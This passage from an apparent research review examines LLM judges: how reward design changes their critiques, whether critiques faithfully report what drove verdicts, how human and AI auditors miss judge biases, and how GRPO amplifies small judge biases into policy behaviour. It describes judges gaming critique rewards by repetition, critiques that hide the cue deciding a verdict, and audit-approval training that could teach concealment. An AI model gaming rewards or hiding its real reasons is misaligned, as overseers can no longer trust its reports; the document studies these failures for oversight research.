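| A exceeds 100 characters; B does not | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |
| **Score** | 0/4 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The third row shows the difference best. Both models correctly chose B, so a test of accuracy would score them the same, but they gave different reasons. The first of A's ads is 119 characters long with its hashtags, and o3 reported that A broke the limit. The smaller model, o3-mini, credited B for *stating* that its ads were under 100 characters and faulted A for not giving a count. It also praised B's emoji and clear labels.

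The same gap appeared across the whole test set. Among 19 models, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but recovered almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on recovering these reasons. The scores barely changed when Wang and colleagues used a different model for the matching. Models also ranked in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85) on a second test set of 207 pieces of creative writing assessed by a separate group of annotators.

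The paper calls being right for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". This could confuse readers, because in AI safety the term normally refers to a model that behaves well during training to conceal that it has different goals. Nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was concealing a goal.

The score is also biased toward faults. GPT-5 was told to list only problems and errors, so if the experts chose a story because it was funny, the list left that reason out. A true observation doesn't raise the score if no expert made it. In one of the paper's examples, a judge correctly pointed out that an answer had misspelled a character's name, but it scored zero because the experts had listed three other faults. Rationale consistency checks only whether a human reported the same fault, whereas in mathematics a second model can check whether the fault is really there.

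### How the critiques declined

Wang and colleagues trained judges with the same data and procedure but two different rewards, one for the verdict alone and one for both the verdict and the reasons. They then measured rationale consistency on both test sets.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| After outcome-only training | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
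| After training on verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Outcome-only training lowered the judge's score by about 16% on the kind of data it was trained on, and by about 30% on creative writing. The usual training curve would not have shown this, because both judges received nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout. By the end of training, the outcome-only judge's reasons would have received about 24% less reward than the other judge's.

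The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 tag individual reasons with seven kinds of flaw, such as discussing only style or making a claim that nobody could verify from the two answers. The largest change was in one-sided praise, where the judge praises one answer without comparing it with the other. This rose from 17.76% of reasons before training to 61.97% after outcome-only training. Reasons about style alone also became much more common. Before training, most reasons identified something specific, such as the location of an error. Afterwards, more of them resembled "the code has a logical error", with no location given, or "Response B is more detailed".

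*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a similar pattern by counting words. Its outcome-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs across a test set and relied on "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". A judge trained partly on human critiques used 4,436 and more often included words like "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable".

The fact that the reward doesn't depend on the critique isn't enough to explain this, since critiques might then be expected to change in no particular direction or stay as they were. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge drops laborious checks because easier signals earn almost the same reward. Another possible reason is that generic praise such as "Response B is more comprehensive" fits whatever verdict follows, whereas counting the characters in an ad may lead a judge away from the answer that people preferred. Neither explanation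 has been tested directly.

They also suggest that the trained judge often picks the winner first and praises it afterwards. Such a judge would write one-sided praise, but the tags describe only the text, so they cannot show when the judge reached its verdict.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

In the second version, Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward, which is still 1 or 0, by a reward for the judge's reasons. The reasons reward is average precision, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the judge recovers more of the human reasons and puts them near the top of its list. They calculated it by finding the share of reasons so far that matched at each matching reason in the list, then adding up these shares and dividing by the number of human reasons.

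Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge lists five.

| Judge's output | Outcome-only reward | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matches in places 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 |
| Right verdict, matches in places 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36 |
| Right verdict, no matches | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, matches in places 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is harsh in the third row, where a judge that gives the right verdict for a good reason that no human mentioned gets as little reward as one that gives the wrong verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* avoids this by adding a bonus for good reasons to a fixed reward for the right verdict. The formula also doesn't penalize extra reasons at the bottom of the list, and training did not limit how many the judge could give.

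Judges do exploit such gaps. In the same paper, the researchers first rewarded their judge for the share of the human critics' points that it also made, and it learned to write far too many criticisms. A reward that also penalized irrelevant points worked for longer. Late in training, the judge began repeating identical criticisms, which raised the reward for its reasons while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

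The multiplied reward had its intended effect on HelpSteer3, where rationale consistency rose to 0.3718, close to the best of the 19 models in the earlier comparison. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, and 98.7% of reasons cited something specific, though this figure includes reasons that the cited evidence doesn't support. A large gain on HelpSteer3 was to be expected, since the judge had been trained to match human reasons from that dataset.

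The creative writing test is more informative because other people supplied the reasons. The score rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526 on that test. A gain of 0.014 on 207 cases could easily be chance, and the paper gives no confidence interval. Rewarding reasons clearly prevented the fall to 0.1677 that came with outcome-only training, but there's little evidence that it taught the judge to find what a new group of readers would care about. Some of the large gain on HelpSteer3 probably reflects the habits of that dataset's annotators.

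Wang and colleagues next used each judge to train a policy and scored the policies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests. On its hard prompts, the policy trained with the outcome-only judge scored 19.1% (confidence interval 17.5 to 20.9), and the policy trained with the other judge scored 21.2% (19.6 to 23.4). The intervals overlap, so this difference may not be real. The gap was clear on creative writing, where the scores were 62.0% (60.3 to 63.6) and 69.1% (67.5 to 71.0). The policy had scored 41.1% on creative writing before training, so the gain with the outcome-only judge was about three quarters of the gain with the other judge.

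Wang and colleagues attribute the creative writing result to hidden requirements in the prompts, such as a word limit or a required story element. A judge that has stopped checking these will reward stories that ignore them. This explanation is plausible and fits the outcome-only judge's consistency score, which fell furthest on creative writing. But the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in scoring one policy, not how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

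### An attempt by other researchers

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the multiplied reward as a baseline for its own method and found no overall benefit from it. With a small Qwen model as the judge, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 65.9% with or without the reward for reasons. With Gemma 3 12B, it was 66.6% with that reward and 67.4% without it. Policies trained on the Gemma judges also did slightly worse on all three tests when the judge had been rewarded for its reasons.

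However, the outcome-only judge trained on five times as much data, because rewarding reasons requires human reasons, which only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had. The fact that the judge rewarded for reasons still matched it could even count in favor of that reward. The result does show that a developer who has few written explanations and many bare preferences may gain nothing from discarding the bare preferences.

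Other results suggest that rewarding reasons does help when the data are equal. The method proposed in *EnGRICH* uses all 60,000 pairs and has a second model, initially trained on the human critiques, list the points that each critique should cover. Removing the reward for covering those points lowered average accuracy by about two percentage points on both models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the judge's average accuracy was 61.6% without a reward for critiques and 63.4% with it. (The paper's table prints 64.8% for the latter, but the seven scores beside it average 63.4%.)

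### Why human-like reasons may still be unfaithful

The multiplied reward compares the judge's reasons with a human's, and its verdict with a human's. Neither comparison tests whether the verdict depended on the reasons, which a faithful critique requires. A judge could choose whichever answer is longer, list the faults an expert would have found in the shorter one, and earn a high reward whenever people preferred the longer answer.

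The paper's ad example can also be read the opposite way. The smaller model's critique cited B's emoji, labels and stated character limit as strengths. If removing those features would have changed the model's verdict, the critique was faithful, and a developer could see from it exactly what was wrong with the judge. o3's critique gave better reasons, but they may not have been the ones that determined its verdict. Testing this would require adding the product's name to A, or shortening A's ads, and running o3 again. The paper doesn't report such a test for any of its judges.

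Training on human reasons could make this problem worse. If a judge lists "B has a cleaner layout" as its top reason and the experts did not mention layout, its reward goes down, even if layout decided the verdict. The judge therefore has much more incentive to stop mentioning layout than to stop relying on it, since relying on it lowers the reward only when layout points to the wrong answer. The sharp fall in reasons about style would appear whether the judge had stopped relying on style or had merely stopped mentioning it.

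After outcome-only training, a judge that favors tidy formatting may write "well organized and comprehensive" in critique after critique, and an auditor who notices the repetition has a clue to the bias. After training on human reasons, the same judge might write about missing product names and broken length limits instead, which would make its critiques look much better but remove that clue.

In one of the paper's experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. They mention this briefly and don't report how often it happened. The judge wrote its reasons first, so it could have based its verdict on them, but sometimes it did not. Training the judge to write the reasons a human would write was not enough to keep its verdicts consistent with those reasons.

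Restoring the verdict reward fixed the contradictions, but that is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. People's reasons usually support their choices, so a judge that learns to imitate both will produce reasons and verdicts that fit together, even if it arrives at them separately. Its critiques will also resemble human ones, but their faithfulness remains unknown.

Wang and colleagues can best defend their training method by pointing to the judges' verdicts, which also improved on tests unrelated to matching reasons. Compared with outcome-only training, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for the 14-billion-parameter judge and from 84.9% to 87.1% for the 30-billion-parameter one. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions of knowledge and logic, it rose from 70.0% to 79.1% and from 75.7% to 82.0%, respectively. Gains this large would be odd if the reasons had no effect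 on the verdicts. The natural explanation is that a judge that has to look for specific faults finds more of them and uses them to reach its verdict.

This is a good argument that training on reasons changed how the judges decide. The RM-Bench results strengthen it because the benchmark presents right and wrong answers in several styles, from concise text to detailed formatting, to detect judges that reward presentation. A judge that had only learned to hide a preference for formatting would probably not improve on this benchmark.

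But a gain in average accuracy doesn't show that any particular critique gives the real reason for its verdict. Learning to spot faults could improve both the verdict and the critique without making either depend on the other. A judge that is right 87% of the time can still favor answers that carry a recent date or an expert's name, and these benchmarks don't test for that. In the cue-swap studies, GPT-4o gave plausible reasons while the date on the answer was changing its choice.

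The human reasons may not have been faithful either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. An annotator may prefer an answer because it is longer, then look for faults in the other one to fill in the explanation box. A judge trained on thousands of such explanations would learn to do the same.

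Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running the cue-swap test on the same judge before training, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on both verdicts and reasons. If rewarding reasons lowered the verdict shift rate, the judge would be relying less on the cue. If the shift rate stayed the same while the cue acknowledgment rate fell, the training would have taught the judge to better hide what its verdicts are based on.

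## What human auditors can and cannot learn from a judge's critique

Developers who rely on a judge often have people check it. In a typical audit, an auditor draws a sample of verdicts, reads the critique beside each one and decides whether the verdict seems sound. If nearly all the verdicts seem sound, the auditor approves the judge. Otherwise the auditor corrects the bad verdicts, and developers may use the corrections to retrain the judge. Auditors work this way because reading a short critique takes much less time than grading an answer from scratch.

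Reading does catch some faults. An auditor can compare a critique's claims with the answer, notice when the text argues for a 2 beside a score of 8, and spot a judge that openly gives extra marks for bullet points. But the audit can also fail in three ways, which the earlier example of a judge scoring an explanation of the seasons can illustrate:

- The critique omits the cause. Bullet points earned the reply its 8, but the critique praises the astronomy. The auditor checks the astronomy, finds it mostly right and approves.
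- The critique persuades the auditor of a wrong verdict. It repeats the reply's claim that the Earth's axis tilts by 32 degrees, and the auditor, who doesn't remember the figure, accepts it.
- The auditor shares the judge's bias. The critique says openly that the bullet points decided the score. The auditor also likes bullet points, and approves.

Of omission, persuasion and shared bias, only omission makes a critique unfaithful. A critique can persuade an auditor to accept a wrong verdict while accurately reporting what the judge relied on, and an auditor who shares the judge's bias may approve a critique that fully discloses that bias. More faithful critiques would therefore help against omission but do little about persuasion or shared bias.

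### How many critiques an auditor has to read

Suppose that 30% of a judge's verdicts depend on a cue, and that 2% of the critiques for those verdicts disclose it. The numbers are invented, but they are kinder to the auditor than some measured ones, such as GPT-4o's 30-point shift on dates with no mention of a date in 200 critiques. A critique picked at random then has a 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 chance of containing a disclosure. The chance of finding at least one disclosure in n critiques is:

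1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

An auditor who reads 100 critiques has about a 45% chance of finding at least one disclosure, so more than half of such audits would find none. An auditor who does find something would probably find only one disclosure, which is easy to dismiss as a slip. If the auditor acts only after seeing three, the chance of acting falls to about 2%.

The table shows how the result depends on the disclosure rate when the cue always decides 30% of verdicts.

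| Share of affected critiques that disclose the cue | Chance of at least one disclosure in 100 critiques | Critiques needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 19 |
| 10% | 95% | 99 |
| 2% | 45% | 498 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 1,996 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the auditor might still notice from the verdicts that recent answers keep winning, but the critiques would add no information.

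A swap test on the same 100 cases would change about 30 verdicts, regardless of the critiques' content. Testing only ten cases would give a 97% chance of at least one change.

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the auditor samples them at random, recognizes every disclosure, and isn't misled by passing mentions of a cue that made no difference. A verdict "depends on a cue" if swapping the cue would reverse it. The figures don't account for the few verdicts that would change on a rerun of the same prompt.

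The main advantage of reading critiques is that the auditor doesn't have to know what to look for. A swap test that changes only dates can't show whether the judge favors bullet points. One faithful critique can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, and a swap test can then measure how much that cue matters. Reading critiques is a reasonable way to find possible biases, but a very poor way to establish that a judge has none.

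### Evidence that critiques help people find errors

The best case for reading AI critiques comes from code review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and wrote down what they had done, so they knew what a good critique should mention when they rated critiques of the altered code.

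OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed code with help from CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, outperformed those without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

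In one experiment that resembles an audit, researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer checked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted complaints that were wrong.

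CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of the false claims and produced more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone.

Contractors could confirm a reported bug in the code without knowing why the model had reported it, and the labelers in Saunders and colleagues' study could do the same with flaws in summaries. An auditor can likewise use a judge's critique as a list of things to check in the answer. Even an unfaithful critique can then help the auditor decide whether the verdict was right.

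### When the critique supports a wrong verdict

People are less successful when the AI's text argues for a conclusion that they can't easily check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this with a fact-checking task. They took 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's replies to real users. Trained raters had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

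They also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, reasoned about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority judgment. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

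The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Participants recruited online were right 75.1% of the time without its help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the participants' majority vote. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was worst at. One group worked unaided, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output. The groups averaged 72 members, with no overlap. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the AI could be wrong. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the unaided group.

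| Help shown | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotes and reasoning, without judgments | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Judgment alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
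| Judgment and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) |
| Quotes, reasoning, judgments and confidence | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each answer | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other accuracies in its row and the share of sentences on which the AI was right.)

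Showing people the AI's reasoning along with its judgments helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. These effects nearly canceled out, so the group's overall accuracy was about the same as that of the unaided group. An auditor who reads a critique beside a verdict sees much the same combination. Audits are meant to find wrong verdicts, so accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong matters most, and on those cases this group did worse than chance.

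Only the search results with selected quotes improved overall accuracy. The quotes came word for word from web pages, and participants had to draw their own conclusions from them. This help raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not significantly lower it when the AI was wrong.

Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for participants who got at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus improved unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but participants who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse than the unaided group.

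The results changed as participants gained experience. In a later wave, with an average of 471 people per condition, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, including the confidence score, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A display that helps beginners may be useless or harmful to experienced auditors. A company that tests its audit procedure only once, on new staff, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

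The study tested mistaken fact-checking, and no one had shown that the AI's critiques were unfaithful. When the AI misjudged a sentence, its reasoning may have accurately described a poor search. The results therefore don't indicate how often auditors miss a cue that a critique omits. They support a narrower conclusion about persuasion, that people who see a verdict with reasons can adopt a wrong verdict they would have avoided on their own, despite warnings and a financial incentive.

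Unfaithful critiques would probably mislead auditors at least as much, because the participants could search the web for the disputed facts, while auditors cannot look up why a judge preferred one answer to another. This is an inference from a related task, however, and the 45% does not measure how well people audit judges.

### More research can increase trust in a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors correct these mistakes when they take longer and check more. In the study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it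 was right on 75% of the questions.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when that answer was wrong. They moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but on average it did not reverse the AI's influence. The pattern persisted in the second wave of participants, even though the researchers offered them a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

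Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. A long answer contains many claims, and a participant who confirms three of them may trust a conclusion that depends on a fourth. Misleading search results could have had a similar effect, since the questions were hard and the same web pages might have misled anyone. Either problem could also mislead an auditor who confirms the true statements in a critique and takes them as support for the verdict.

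Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the other half. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people, who used web search without AI, also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers. Those two scores show that some people could answer these questions much more accurately than the assisted participants did, but the group is too small to show that people do better without AI.

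In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Those who had first read an argument for each answer were more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. In Jain and colleagues' study, opposing arguments prevented over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because they contained twice as much text as any other form of help. The evidence for showing auditors both sides is mixed.

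*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a related problem in search evaluation called the "rubber-stamp effect", where people who see an AI's label first tend to agree with it, more so as they tire. It recommends planting known errors among the AI's labels and rewarding people who catch them. Planting errors in an audit could show whether auditors notice wrong verdicts, but not whether they notice that a critique omits a cause of the verdict, because a verdict that depends on a cue may still be right. For example, if a judge prefers recent dates and the answer dated 2025 is also the better one, an attentive auditor will approve the verdict and learn nothing about that preference.

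### When the auditor has the same bias

A faithful critique reveals a bias only to an auditor who considers it a bias. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI judges on 150 health questions. Each question had one answer from a health professional and one from GPT-4o, and either answer could be labeled "human-authored" or "AI-generated", correctly or not. Forty people without medical training each rated their trust in 12 answers, and eight AI judges did the same task on the same scale.

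Labels had a small effect on people's trust. On average, they gave answers labeled human-authored a trust score of 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for those labeled AI-generated. The true source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 3.85 and answers written by professionals scoring 3.62. All eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher scores to answers labeled human-authored, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

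In an eye-tracking experiment, participants looked at the label more often when it said human-authored, and at the answer more often when the label said AI-generated. A reassuring label may therefore reduce scrutiny. The pattern was roughly similar in open-weight models, which gave the label more attention per token than the answer, especially when the label said human-authored. The researchers caution that neither eye movements nor a model's attention weights show what caused the rating.

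Suppose a judge's critique says, "This advice comes from a human professional, which makes it more trustworthy." The critique may be faithful, but an auditor who also prefers human advice is likely to find it sensible and miss the bias. Sun and colleagues suggest that judges may have acquired this preference from training on human preferences, although they did not test that. If they are right, auditors and judges would commonly share biases, because auditors resemble the people whose preferences were used to train the judges.

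However, people and judges do not always share a bias. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw the same kind of source label on every comment, or no labels at all. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 when participants thought a person had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 without a label. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two of these conditions.

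GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, so the difference between the results probably comes more from the task than from the models. A source label is arguably relevant to whether someone should trust medical advice, but not to whether an argument is valid. In the fallacy study, a human auditor who could see the labels would have been less reliable than the AI judge and might have overturned correct verdicts. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding such labels from auditors, provided they know which labels matter.

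### AI auditors and long explanations

Developers may also have another AI model do the auditing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a problem with this other than the obvious worry that a long, confident explanation will fool the model. They had five AI overseers check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either met every requirement or violated exactly one. The overseers saw customer reviews, and whenever there was a violation, one of the reviews revealed it.

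The researchers varied the account of how another AI had supposedly reached the recommendation. Some overseers' prompts contained no account, while others had a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough with an added claim that the AI had double-checked the requirement in question. This claim was false for bad recommendations. All the accounts came from a template, so none described real checking.

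Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, and they nearly always named the right violation. But they also rejected good ones, and when the reviews did not say which restaurant they were about, false rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The overseers' ability to tell good work from bad barely changed. False rejections rose because they demanded more proof before approving anything.

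The effect varied widely between models. For Qwen3-Next 80B, false rejections rose from 58% with the most basic prompt to 96% with the one containing the false claim of double-checking. They rose only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, increases too small to be statistically clear. Qwen reported almost the same confidence when it wrongly rejected good work (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted it (94.9), so developers could not have used its confidence to filter out the mistakes.

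The overseers had to give reasons, and in about 355 of 592 false rejections (60%) they said they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding the restaurant's name to each review. The complaint disappeared, and false rejections fell to 342, which is strong evidence that the stated reason was partly faithful. But the total fell by only 250, so some cases were apparently still rejected after their stated reason was removed. The overseers now more often objected that nothing positively confirmed a requirement. In those cases, they may have had two sufficient reasons from the start and mentioned only one, or the missing names may never have been the real obstacle.

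For audits of judges, the finding about false rejections probably matters more than the near-perfect detection of violations. It suggests that developers should test an AI auditor on verdicts they know to be good, because an auditor that rejects nearly everything will also catch nearly every error. The study doesn't show that AI auditors can detect an unfaithful critique, because the evidence of a violation was always on the screen, whereas an omitted cue leaves no such evidence in the critique or the answer. The study used only 19 tasks, all about restaurants, so the exact rates may not apply to other work.

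### Retraining a judge on auditors' approval

Audits can also change the judge. If developers reward it for critiques that auditors approve, training will favor critiques that auditors find convincing, which may not be faithful.

Suppose a judge prefers recent answers and writes several critiques for the same verdict. One correctly gives the answer's date as the reason, and the others cite its clarity. An auditor who thinks dates are irrelevant rejects the accurate critique and approves the others. Training then makes the approved critiques more likely but doesn't weaken the judge's preference for recent answers, because every critique in the comparison came with the same verdict.

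If retraining cut the disclosure rate in the earlier arithmetic from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of finding at least one disclosure in 100 critiques would drop from 45% to 14%. The judge would probably do better in the next audit than in the last, even though it would depend on dates exactly as much as before.

This conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment. Neither Jain and colleagues nor the other studies of human checkers trained a judge on auditors' approval and then tested whether its critiques became less faithful. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that training on human reasons made critiques more convincing but did not test whether the critiques were faithful.

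McAleese and colleagues' work on CriticGPT also suggests that approval is a weak training signal when raters don't know what a critique should contain. They had contractors plant bugs in code partly because people may struggle to verify obscure claims or notice when a critique omits an important problem, and partly because style influences which critique people prefer. When the researchers trained a critic only on code without planted bugs, raters agreed with one another less, and the critic did much worse in automated tests.

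Auditors could counteract the incentive by approving candid critiques while marking the verdicts wrong. Correcting the verdicts would discourage the bias itself, but only when the cue had led to a wrong answer. Rewarding candor could also teach a judge to mention dates in every critique, whether or not they affected the verdict. To reward only true disclosures, auditors would need to know what each verdict depended on before rating the critique, just as the contractors knew where the bugs were.

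## How reinforcement learning turns a judge's inconsistencies into reward

If a judge gives slightly higher scores to answers with bullet points, training a policy on those scores can make the policy use bullet points habitually, whatever reasons the judge gives in its critiques. The size of this effect depends on how training converts scores into changes to the policy, and on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

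### One training step

GRPO, the algorithm that developers often use to train judges, can also train a policy on a judge's scores. One step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The number that comes out is the answer's *advantage*.
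5. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, give the formula, which also has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero:

Advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

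Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers, and two of them use bullet points. The judge gives 8 to those two and 7 to the rest, so the average is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The answers with bullet points get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the others get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation and get +1.62 and −0.54.) Since the answers are equally good, the bullet points account for the whole update.

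If the bullet points are worth only 0.1 points, the scores are 7.1 and 7. The differences and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. A judge that gives whole-number scores cannot produce a 0.1-point difference, but a weighted rubric or an average over several runs can.

### When a small bonus matters

The division in step 4 gives each question a similar influence on training, which is useful when scores vary more widely on some questions than on others. But it also treats a trivial difference like a large one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in AI agents that earn small extra rewards along the way. When every attempt in a group fails at the main task, the division turns tiny differences in the extra rewards into full-sized advantages. Some researchers skip the division, as Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026)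 did in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* when they trained policies on writing and other open-ended tasks.

Leaving out the division reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example with a 0.1-point bonus, the advantages would be +0.075 and −0.025, which still push the policy toward bullet points, but less strongly.

Real differences in quality also weaken the effect. Suppose the eight answers deserve scores of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the bullet points appear in one of the worst answers and one of the best. The table compares this group with the group of equally good answers.

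| Quality of the answers | Bonus for bullet points | Average advantage with bullet points | Average advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| All equal | 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| From 5 to 8 | 1 | +0.63 | −0.21 |
| From 5 to 8 | 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.02 |

When answers vary in quality, a bonus of 0.1 has almost no influence on a single step, because most of the update goes toward making good answers more likely. But a policy's answers to one question are often similar in quality, and they may become more similar as training goes on. *Part I* (2025), an experimental study of reinforcement learning techniques, found that when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation of their scores becomes extremely small, and dividing by it greatly inflates the advantages. The division made little difference when scores varied widely.

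Random noise in the scores also weakens the effect of a small bonus. Suppose the eight answers are equally good, bullet points are worth 0.1 points, and the judge's scores vary at random by about half a point. The larger standard deviation reduces the average gap between answers with and without bullet points from 2.3 to about 0.2. In a single group, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.8 in either direction, which hides the bonus. But over 1,000 groups, the chance differences average out to less than 0.03, while the gap of 0.2 remains. A training run that uses 32 questions per step gets through 1,000 groups in about 31 steps.

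### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors in a reward from systematic ones. For a task with right and wrong answers, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a keyword.

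Random errors weaken the reward without changing which answers earn more on average. If a judge accepts a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of the right ones, then:

Average reward for right answers − average reward for wrong answers = 1 − *a* − *b*

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. If it rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, right answers earn 0.6 more on average than wrong ones, compared with 1 more under a judge that makes no errors. Training still moves the policy in the right direction, though usually more slowly. If both error rates are 50%, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, so the reward can't teach the policy to prefer right answers.

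Policies can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, and in a third experiment, reversing them on only 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3 to 5 points.

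Some systematic errors also do little damage. If a judge adds a point to every answer in the group, subtracting the average removes it. A preference for whichever answer comes first also cancels out, provided the policy's answers always appear in the same place. A policy usually cannot change the date label beside its answer, so a judge that prefers recent dates will distort a benchmark more than training. The harmful errors are those that depend on what the policy writes, such as bullet points, an apology at the start or a confident tone.

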